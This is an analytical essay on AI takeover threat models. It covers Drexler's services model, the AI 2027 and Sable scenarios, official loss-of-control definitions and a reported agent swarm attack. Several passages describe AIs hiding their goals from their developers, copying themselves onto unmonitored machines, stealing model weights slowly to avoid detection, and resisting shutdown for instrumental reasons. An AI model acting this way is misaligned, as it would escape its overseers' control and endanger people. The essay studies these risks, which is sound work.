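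Drexler sees no obvious limit to the pace of this process, and he doesn't think supervision would slow it much. Basic research produces components, such as a better training method, that have no effect on the world until somebody builds them into a product. Building products would take more human guidance, but customers have to explain what they want anyway.

Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the report in 2019, sees a parallel with Drexler's earlier career. Drexler first described nanotechnology based on tiny machines that copied themselves. After people worried that the machines might multiply out of control, he recommended factories in which no single machine could copy itself. CAIS similarly keeps recursive improvement, but no individual machine improves itself.

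Drexler therefore keeps the first two premises of the argument for a single dominant AI, that AI can improve itself and that the improvements compound. He leaves the third, that one project gets far ahead of the others, partly open. He expects research capacity to spread widely, but allows that accelerating progress could also concentrate capabilities. One company or state with the best services might then have no rival, even though no single machine was in charge.

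### How services could design a drug

Drexler argues that AI could automate medical research without anyone having to define human welfare for it. For example, a group of hospitals that wants a drug for a rare kidney disease might use six kinds of service.

1. A *consulting* service questions the doctors and writes down what they want, including which side effects would be unacceptable.
2. A *modelling* service predicts which proteins the drug would have to act on.
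3. Several *design* services each get a day and a fixed amount of computing to propose fifty molecules.
4. *Critic* services earn credit for finding faults in the proposals, such as likely damage to the liver.
5. A *planning* service lays out laboratory tests and trials, with their costs and risks, for people to approve or reject.
6. A *monitoring* service watches for problems in patients and reports them to the developers.

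A design service whose fifty molecules all fail doesn't look for another way to succeed, because its job ended when it handed them over. The hospitals hold the long-term aim of curing the disease and decide at each stage whether to continue. If they told one agent to cure the disease, that agent would have to hold the aim itself. It might then have a reason to acquire money, avoid being switched off or deceive a regulator who stood in its way.

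McCluskey expects this way of working to delay a cure by hours or perhaps months while people check the steps, and thinks most people would accept the delay. A harder problem is that something has to call the services in the right order and decide what to do when a trial fails. If the hospitals give that job to another service, the system may end up with the long-term aim after all.

### What Drexler does not claim

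CAIS partly describes how companies develop AI and partly recommends continuing that way. Drexler does not forecast that the result will be safe. He thinks people will probably build AGI agents unless somebody prevents it, because so many want to and good services would make agents easier to build. He finds "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. In a later review of his own report, he wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

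His hope, as in his exchange with Yudkowsky about collusion, is that people will build defences first, with the help of superhuman services.

Services could cause great harm even if no such agent appeared. Criminals and armies could misuse them, and companies could sell products that please people while harming them, as the makers of addictive games already do. States could race one another for better services, and a state that kept a breakthrough in computer hardware secret might gain a large lead and strike before others could respond. Wiener's fear of people who use machines to control everyone else fits these dangers better than the story of Colossus does, because the services would do what their owners wanted.

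Someone could also combine services into an agent with an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible. Drexler thinks this is likely enough to present "particularly difficult problems". He adds that interacting services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

### Would agents replace tools?

The dispute over tools and agents is older than CAIS. In 2012 Karnofsky asked why developers couldn't keep AI as a tool, like a map program that shows a route and leaves the driving to the user. When Alexander showed his review to others, many pointed him to an essay by the writer Gwern and a post by Yudkowsky on why tools might not stay tools.

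An agent can work faster than a tool because it doesn't wait for a person to approve each step. It may also think better. People decide which book to read, whose advice to seek and which part of a problem to try first, and Alexander wonders whether systems that can't make such choices will eventually fall behind those that can. If agents are more effective, he expects pressure to build them.

Drexler answers that clients want results, and that agents with limited tasks can be among the services. He accepts that people may hand over decisions in markets and battles, where a fraction of a second can matter. He thinks they are less likely to hand over strategic decisions, because they usually have time to compare plans and senior decision-makers will want to keep their authority. In Critch's story, by contrast, company boards give up oversight to keep pace with competitors.

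Shah has a different reason to expect integrated systems to win, which is the success of *end-to-end* training. Developers train one network to get from raw input to final result, instead of building and joining separate parts. By 2019 this approach had overtaken more structured ones in computer vision and language, and seemed to be doing the same in robotics. Shah expected services to come first because they need less computing power, and integrated systems to replace them at most tasks once developers had enough computing power and data.

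Drexler replied that no single training task covers general intelligence. He asked what inputs and what score could train one system to hold a conversation, guide a vehicle and do AI research, when researchers still struggled to transfer skills between similar games. In emails to Shah, he attributed the belief that agents are more efficient to an "illusion of simplicity", in which combining all the machinery in one agent hides its complexity without reducing it.

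### Could the services add up to an agent?

A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern states that anyone whose choices meet certain standards of consistency acts as if maximising the average value of some score, called utility. Drexler points out that these standards are very easy to meet. A program that never does anything meets them, and so can a translation program whose utility depends only on the sentence it is translating. This counts against the conclusion, drawn by some writers, that a rational superintelligence, or a system made of rational parts, would push the world towards one goal.

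A group of consistent agents need not be consistent itself. Suppose three services rank three drug designs and settle disagreements by majority vote.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | A | B | C |
| Service 2 | B | C | A |
| Service 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so no single score can represent them. Drexler concludes that a system of competing services is not automatically one agent. But people could still organise services into an agent. If a coordinating service always makes the final decision, the system's choices can be as consistent as the coordinator's.

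In the discussion under Shah's summary, the researcher Wei Dai described how little work this might take. Somebody could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and then connect both to the internet. A planner told to cure cancer might produce a plan that involves deceiving people who would object, even though making the plan was a bounded task. Shah answered that people could ask for something more sensible than the best possible outcome by any means, and could read the plan before anyone used it, but Dai was imagining that someone in a hurry had removed this human review.

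Dai also doubted there would be time to prepare defences. If good services are enough to build a dangerous agent, somebody may build one almost as soon as the services exist. Drexler gives good reasons to think powerful services will arrive no later than agents, but much weaker ones to think they will arrive long before. His plan also depends on responsible organisations developing powerful services well before everyone else, which McCluskey called plausible but one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

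### Goals that nobody specified

Drexler argues that strong optimisation makes a system more specialised, just as a car built for racing can't carry a busload of passengers. If developers train a system for one task and penalise it for wasted computing, it should lose abilities that the task doesn't require. He writes that a well-optimised component would have no spare computing time for planning world domination.

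This argument works against goals that use resources and bring no benefit in training. If a habit uses 1 per cent of a system's computing and does nothing for its score, training should tend to remove it. But if the habit raises the score by more than the lost computing lowers it, training should strengthen the habit, even if it causes trouble elsewhere. Christiano's influence-seeking systems would survive training for this reason.

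Shah agreed that systems trained this way would probably specialise in bounded tasks, but still worried about *inner optimisers*. An inner optimiser is a process that forms inside a model during training and searches for ways to achieve a goal that may differ from the one its developers intended. Shah also warned that separating learning from use gives less protection if a model can plan or store information while it works. Drexler would limit what each component can remember and whom it can contact. Those limits could contain an unwanted goal, but training could still produce one.

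### Drexler's review after four years

OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report appeared. In 2023, when GPT-4 was new, he reassessed the report. He thought his abstract model still fitted quite well, but language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems for particular jobs. Instead, one general model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and developers could adapt it to a particular job with extra training or written instructions.

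Drexler judged that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his claim that a single broad agent would be much harder to build than a collection of services. General agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to develop them. A language model may have no goals of its own, but it can play a character that has them, and Drexler warned that it could readily act out the worst kinds of agent behaviour.

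He did not change his advice. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful agent would be safer or more valuable than a team of systems with limited tasks. He expected the greatest danger to come from irresponsible, power-seeking or malicious people.

### Services, agents and swarms in 2025 and 2026

Companies now sell access to general models, and customers use the same model as a translator, a programmer or a research assistant. Commercially, these are services, much as Drexler expected. But developers also run the same models as agents on long tasks, sometimes with thousands of instances working together, so one product can be both a service and an agent.

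A precise task doesn't necessarily keep such a system within bounds. The agents that attacked Hugging Face each had a narrow assignment with a bounded result, but nothing effectively limited how they could achieve it, and they broke into another company's computers. This supports Drexler's insistence on limiting resources and communication.

| What Drexler expected in 2019 | How it looked in 2026 |
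|---|---|
| AI would speed up AI research task by task, without a mind that rewrites itself | Held so far. Models write code, generate training data and grade other models' answers |
| Developers would mostly build separate systems for separate tasks | Failed for language and code, though specialised systems remain in fields such as protein design |
| A released system could stay fixed while it worked | Held for the weights of most models, but agents can save notes and share files |
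| Customers would have little reason to want general agents | Failed as a forecast of what companies would build |
| People could follow a system's work by watching messages between its parts | Partly held. Investigators could read the July agents' messages, but needed AI to get through them |
| Superhuman security services would be ready before dangerous agents | Undecided |

The success of general models makes the last of these expectations harder to rely on. Drexler's period of preparation depended on services and agents being substantially different products. If the same model can be either, a company that has built a superhuman security service may also have built most of a superhuman agent. That strengthens Dai's objection, although the company could still use the model for defence first and restrict who else could run it.

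### General ability from a network of agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since returned to the idea that a group could have general ability that none of its members has, in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). Their *patchwork AGI hypothesis* is that general intelligence might first appear when less capable agents with complementary skills and tools coordinate their work. They say most safety research assumes a single AGI and concentrates on making individual systems safe.

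Suppose one agent can interpret chemistry papers, a second can order materials, and a third can operate laboratory equipment. Safety tests of each agent alone might reveal no danger, even if the three could make a dangerous substance together. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because 100 agents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) identifies the same gap between checking individual agents and checking the whole system, and proposes monitoring networks as well as single models for AGI-level ability.

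Drexler mostly imagined developers who choose the components and decide which ones can communicate. A patchwork could form without that plan, as agents from different companies begin to buy one another's services. It would have no developer to test it before release and no owner who could switch all of it off. Its parts might also have no common goal, so a patchwork with general ability would not necessarily be an agent, let alone one trying to take over.

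The hypothesis is still hard to test. A swarm of copies of one general model is poor evidence for it, because the copies have much the same skills. Single models have also become so broadly capable that general ability may appear in one of them first, with networks adding to it afterwards. The problem of checking combinations would remain in either case.

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues propose *sandbox economies* as a safeguard. AI agents would trade with one another inside closed or partly closed boundaries. Market rules would govern the trades, auditors could inspect them, and agents would build reputations that affected whether others dealt with them. The paper suggests that high-risk industries might require agents to pass tests in a sealed economy before they enter the real one.

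Current technology is making open connections easier. The Model Context Protocol gives models a standard way to use outside tools and data, and Agent2Agent gives agents from different developers a standard way to communicate. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes the default outcome as an unplanned economy with no effective boundary, in which AI agents trade alongside people.

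## What current takeover scenarios assume

Most recent takeover scenarios begin with one company training a general model and running it as many agents, rather than with an unplanned economy of AI agents. They then combine ideas that theorists usually treat separately, such as a pact between rival AIs and a society that can't function without AI.

### *AI 2027*: many copies and a treaty

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They described the scenario as one of many possible futures. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for such events, but their median estimates were later. In July 2025 they moved their median another year and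 a half later.

By March 2027 OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which together do as much programming as 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Research on better algorithms goes only four times as fast as it would without AI, because other work holds it up and each extra programmer helps less. OpenBrain then trains the copies to work together by giving a thousand of them chips, an internet connection and a research problem, and scoring them on their joint progress. The copies cooperate because the company has rewarded cooperation, as OpenAI had done before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

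OpenBrain later finds evidence that the next model, Agent-4, is working against it. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using Agent-4 because it fears losing to China, whose spies have already stolen an earlier model. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 wins the trust of the company and the government, which give it more and more to run.

China's leading system is misaligned too. The two AIs negotiate a treaty under which both countries will switch to a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Both governments expect it to keep the peace, but it pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals, like the merged successor Ruthenis described. In 2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons to free up the space and resources they are using.

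In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds safer models. A deal between AIs again decides the outcome, because the Chinese system betrays its government in return for resources in distant space.

The race between America and China is dangerous even before the AIs make their pact. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons. If America were on track to get superintelligence three months before China, China might consider attacking American data centres rather than accept defeat. He hopes both countries would foresee this and agree on a joint project instead.

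The same team later questioned the idea that a single American company would lead. OpenBrain's competitors in *AI 2027* are three to nine months behind, but by early 2026 several real companies seemed to be competing for first place. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore gives OpenBrain two rivals, each only one month behind. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, this shortens the lag, so an attack on the rivals would have to be much faster to succeed. The 2026 scenario also drops the assumption that OpenBrain could simply switch Agent-4 off.

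### Sable: one AI in many places

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a simpler story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to SuperSummary's study guide, a company called Galvanic has just finished training Sable, an advanced reasoning model. Sable has a long-term memory, becomes more capable when more chips run it in parallel, and reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read.

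Galvanic sets its AI, Sable, to work on a large collection of mathematical problems. Sable works out that its makers will change it if they discover what it wants, so it hides its aims and gets copies of itself onto computers that Galvanic doesn't watch. The copies acquire money and human helpers. Sable eventually releases an engineered disease, and the survivors depend on Sable for medicine and labour. Sable uses this time to become far more intelligent, and humanity dies out as Sable converts the planet to its own purposes.

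Sable is the closest modern relative of Colossus. It has many copies, but they think and act as one, and no other AI of similar ability opposes it. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration, because they think the outcome is easier to predict than the route to it. Similarly, a novice playing a chess champion can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them.

A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8^10). The general warning could still be right, since many other scenarios may end the same way. But this makes the warning hard to test. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* names Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu among the book's critics, and their reply is titled "Unfalsifiable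 stories of doom".

Storytelling also affects how many AIs a scenario includes, because readers can follow one character with one plan much more easily than a hundred systems with changing alliances. AI in Context simplified the plot even further for its forty-minute video about Sable. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the video cut or simplified several events for length and changed others to make Sable more like present-day AI. These choices are sensible, but they have nothing to do with how likely the events are. A scenario written as a story will tend to have a single protagonist whether or not a real takeover would, so the popularity of Sable or Agent-4 is no evidence that one AI is the most likely danger.

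### Official descriptions of losing control

Governments and companies have to prepare for dangers that nobody has turned into a story, so their descriptions have no characters and little plot. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about thirty countries, wrote the International AI Safety Report. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 edition describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control. This could happen if systems became able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. The experts judged that current systems could not yet do this, though they were improving at some of the necessary skills.

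The first edition, from January 2025, defined loss of control as involving "one or more" AI systems and no clear way of regaining control. It distinguished *active* loss of control, in which AI works to undermine people's control, from *passive* loss of control, in which people stop supervising systems that seem too complicated to check or trustworthy enough not to need checking. The passive kind leads towards gradual disempowerment.

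Neither definition requires AI to rule anything. A program that copies itself from server to server faster than anyone can delete it is out of control even if it never influences a government. Worldwide rule is the extreme case, and officials also need terms for less extreme ones. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) plots twelve scenarios from earlier writing by how severe and how lasting the damage would be, with economic impact as a rough measure. It sorts them into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, uses a scale whose highest level is a "fundamental compromise of control mechanisms" that corrective measures can't repair. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, which would give people time to watch for warning signs.

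AI companies take a narrower approach. Their safety frameworks specify which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections it would then need. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that improves itself. It tracks a risk only if it could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and if that harm would be instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

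Google DeepMind's framework of the same year includes a test of whether a model could understand its situation and act stealthily enough to undermine human control. The versions of Anthropic's policy in force during 2025 set one threshold at the ability to do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. These thresholds measure capabilities, so a model could cross any of them without having goals.

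*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* reports that companies usually base their tests of AI abilities on weapons, cyber attacks and sudden loss of control, but not gradual loss of control. The paper also observes that people commonly analyse AI risks as the product of a single system, and that dangers arising from interactions between systems need different methods, such as mapping which agents deal with one another. A developer can test its own model before release, but it can't test an economy that doesn't exist yet. The companies' focus on single models and sudden harm therefore reflects what they can measure, and isn't a forecast that a takeover would come from one model.

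### Amodei's warning about the internet

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a danger from a swarm of AI agents rather than a single machine. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow down. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first part of a three-part plan, according to Franzen (2026), *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*. One of Amodei's reasons was the Hugging Face attack, whose agents he called a "fanatically devoted collective" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*). He worried that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers controlled by an attacker.

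Security specialists disagreed about whether AI agents could take over the internet. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who considers taking over the entire internet nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. She would first ask what "take over" means in practice. Greg Notch, of the security company Expel, complained that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to explain how those plots would become reality. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, gave few details, and the agents he was extrapolating from had been taking a hacking test with their safety filters off.

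On the other side, Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel argued that a swarm could do damage worldwide by breaking into only a few widely used software suppliers. Hackers have also begun to use AI for such work. Researchers at the company Calif used it to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to their owners' contacts without anyone clicking anything.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, pointed to the swarm's need for computing power. An ordinary botnet costs little to run because its software is small enough for almost any hijacked device. By contrast, *AI 2027* imagines the weights of Agent-2, a large AI model, as a file of about 2.5 terabytes, more than 150 times what a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold. The hijacked devices could carry out orders, but the models giving the orders would have to run in data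 centres. A company that sells access to a model can cut the attackers off, and attackers who run a freely available model have to pay for the computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". This constraint would be much weaker if the swarm could break into data centres and use their chips without paying or being noticed.

Even a successful swarm would have far less power than Colossus. Amodei mentioned damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, which is less than 1 per cent of what the world produces in a year, though he expected the harm to grow as AI improved. Controlling a country's computers would give a swarm enormous power to disrupt and blackmail its government. But it would not by itself give the swarm soldiers or courts, and people could still disconnect machines and rebuild them. The swarm would achieve a takeover only if it could use the disruption to gain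 power that people couldn't win back.

### Why an AI without malice might seek power

None of these scenarios requires AI to hate humanity. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that asking whether it will makes danger seem to depend on a humanlike emotion. They would rather ask what a system is trying to achieve, what it can do and whether anyone can intervene.

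The usual explanation of why such a system might want power is *instrumental convergence*, Bostrom's term for an argument that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made in 2008. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else, as people usually want money for what it buys. Agents with many different final goals share some instrumental goals. For example, an AI that runs a railway and one that proves theorems will both probably achieve more if they stay switched on, keep their present goals and get more computing power. If people might interfere with any of these, both AIs have a reason to prevent it.

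A simplified calculation makes the argument clearer. Suppose an AI that accepts shutdown gets one outcome, while an AI that stays on can choose any of *n* others. If its goal ranks all the outcomes in a random order, the chance that its favourite requires staying on is

*n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

which is 75 per cent for three outcomes and 99 per cent for ninety-nine. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind for agents that always choose the best available plan.

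The calculation assumes random goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. They might train an AI to want to obey a shutdown order, which would make the number of other outcomes irrelevant. The argument is also weaker for an AI with a short task, such as translating a page, because extra power would hardly help. Resistance is also risky, since a failed attempt could lead people to delete the system. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that resources and continued operation may become useful to an AI, but stress that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power or resist people.

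The main objection, from Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), is that the theory tacitly assumes an AI single-mindedly pursues one coherent goal. He thinks real models are psychologically much messier. They learn to imitate many kinds of people and characters from their training data, so they may have a mixture of motives and habits instead of a master plan.

*On the Adolescence of Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes the word "assumption". People who expect AI to have a coherent goal have argued for that conclusion. They usually argue that long, difficult projects require an agent to keep steering towards the same result, so training that rewards success at such projects will tend to produce agents that do so. Nobody has established how far that tendency goes. A model could be very persistent at each task and still have no goal that lasts from one task to the next.

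The objection weakens the case for an AI that secretly plans for years, but it doesn't remove the danger. Amodei himself suggests that a model might turn against people for stranger reasons, such as having been trained on many stories about AIs that rebel. A group of AIs with mixed motives could also do great harm if those motives led most of them to act together for long enough.

### What replaced the missiles

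The government gives Colossus nuclear weapons on its first day. In recent scenarios, the AI usually starts with little more than a network connection and has to gain power over people step by step.

Takeover scenarios often begin with hacking. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 could break into other companies' servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, but the team's tests don't establish whether it would want to. Chinese agents also steal the model in the story, using an insider's password to reach about 25 servers and take roughly 4 per cent of the weights from each. They transfer each piece over a couple of minutes, slowly enough to avoid an obvious jump in network traffic, and finish in less than two hours. A model with the same access might be able to copy its own weights out in the same way.

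Money and persuasion then give the AI some influence outside computers. It can pay for chips or hire people who don't know who their employer is, and Sable does both. Persuasion matters even more in *AI 2027*, where Agent-5 gives such good advice that officials who doubt it lose the argument. Colossus also relied on people to act for it, but it used threats to make them comply, which an AI that people trust or work for may not need to do.

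In current takeover scenarios, AI gains power mainly because people come to rely on it. The governments in *AI 2027* let AI run factories and weapons because a country that refused would fall behind, and the survivors in the Sable scenario need Sable's medicine. By the time either AI acts openly, people have given it much of what it needs. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) suggested that AIs would control resources directly, instead of through companies, once they had enough military power on their side to stop anyone from taking those resources back. Weapons are still part of such a plot, but they come near the end.

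Command of nuclear weapons also still appears in the literature. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They worry mainly that it would make war between countries more likely. But they also warn that a state might use superintelligence to put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, and that an AI that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch", which would make it a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

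Reliance also makes it easy to imagine a single hidden AI behind ordinary accidents. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* describes failures that occurred at about the same time in November 2026 at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated a contact's suggestion that a superintelligence might be responsible, though he was almost certain that the failures were not cyber attacks. The explanations so far include the installation of a router, a software bug and a lack of network capacity, and nobody has reported evidence of malicious AI.

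### How opinion divides

In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Of the 135 people they contacted, 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that such a catastrophe had happened and divide the probability among several explanations. One was the scenario from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which a single hostile AI rapidly becomes able to dominate the world. Two came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, and the others included war and deliberate misuse.

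The researchers disagreed widely about the scenarios, and most had little confidence in their own answers. They saw a single AI as one serious possibility among several, even before ChatGPT drew attention to the idea of millions of copies. The survey is too old and too small to show what researchers believe now.

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. When the researchers rated how much concern various dangers deserved, the spread of false information came first, with 86 per cent expressing substantial or extreme concern. Other leading worries included engineered viruses and authoritarian rulers who use AI to control their populations. All of these dangers involve people using AI for their own hostile purposes, as Wiener feared.

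Headline probabilities tell us even less about which scenario people have in mind. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Someone could arrive at that figure by fearing a single system like Sable, a hundred rival systems or an accidental war. The same article compares Amodei's swarm with *The Terminator*, although the July agents were trying to pass a test, not to destroy humanity as Skynet does.

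Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the reasons for such opinions. They used a group of language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. The models found 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk. Of the 9,182 possible pairings of opposed conclusions by different speakers, 82 per cent contradicted each other outright. The speakers mostly agreed about what AI can do today and that extinction would be bad, but disagreed about what will happen next and what causes what. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of researchers, so the totals don't show how common either view is.

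The study's main example pairs the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun argues against the idea of an AI with no rival. He expects discoveries in AI to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage, and he expects people's own AI assistants to protect them from manipulative ones. Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence forever would require extremely complex software with no bugs for a hundred years or more, and that a single failure might leave no second chance. His argument would apply equally to one AI or a thousand, so LeCun could be right that no AI will leave the others behind and still not have answered it.

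### The scenarios against the seven features

The table compares five of these descriptions with the world computer. "Kept" means a feature is present much as it was in *Colossus*, and "changed" means something similar remains. "Absent" means the description doesn't require the feature but may still allow it.

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Sable | International AI Safety Report | Companies' frameworks | Amodei's swarm |
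|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | Absent: hundreds of thousands of copies | Changed: one model, running in many places | Absent: any number of systems | Changed: developers test one model at a time | Absent: many agents |
| One will | Changed: a compromise between two AIs | Kept: all copies act as one | Absent: systems need not agree | Absent: most tests measure ability | Changed: a collective with mixed motives |
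| No rival | Changed: the rival becomes a partner | Kept: no equal AI opposes it | Absent | Absent | Absent: defenders and other AIs remain |
| Worldwide control | Kept | Kept | Changed: out of control, but not necessarily in charge | Absent: the thresholds are far lower | Changed: computers, but not governments |
| Hostile or dictatorial purpose | Changed: people are in the way | Changed: people are in the way | Absent | Absent in the AI, though its users may be hostile | Absent: damage is a side effect |
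| Sudden seizure | Changed: years of growing trust, then a quick attack | Changed: secret preparation, then open control | Absent: it could be fast or slow | Kept, as one of two ways to qualify | Kept, though Amodei gives no timetable for the attack |
| Permanence | Kept: nearly everyone dies | Kept: everyone dies | Changed: no clear way back | Changed: harm beyond remedy is the other way to qualify | Changed: persistent, but perhaps removable |

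Some of these marks are debatable. Amodei's phrase about a devoted collective would justify "kept" for one will, but the investigators of the July attack found agents that bargained, hesitated and protected their own chances. Those findings are better evidence than a phrase in an essay, so "changed" seems fairer. Consensus-1 could also be marked "kept" for one will if the comparison began on the day it replaced its two predecessors. Colossus, too, has one will only after it joins Guardian.

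Hostile purpose is harder to judge. Consensus-1 deliberately kills people, and its lack of hatred would make no difference to its victims. Hostile purpose is still marked "changed" because the motive affects what might have prevented the killing. Nobody could have bargained with AM, which wanted people to suffer. An AI that wants land or computing power might accept another way of getting them, or might never have become dangerous if its developers had given it a more limited goal.

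Permanence has the weakest support of the features marked "kept". Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even an unprecedented disaster wouldn't automatically kill everyone, because people live in many places and conditions and some could adapt. Anyone making a complete argument for permanence has to explain why no group of survivors would recover. In both stories a superintelligence hunts down or outlasts the survivors, so permanence depends on the AI staying capable and determined long after it wins.
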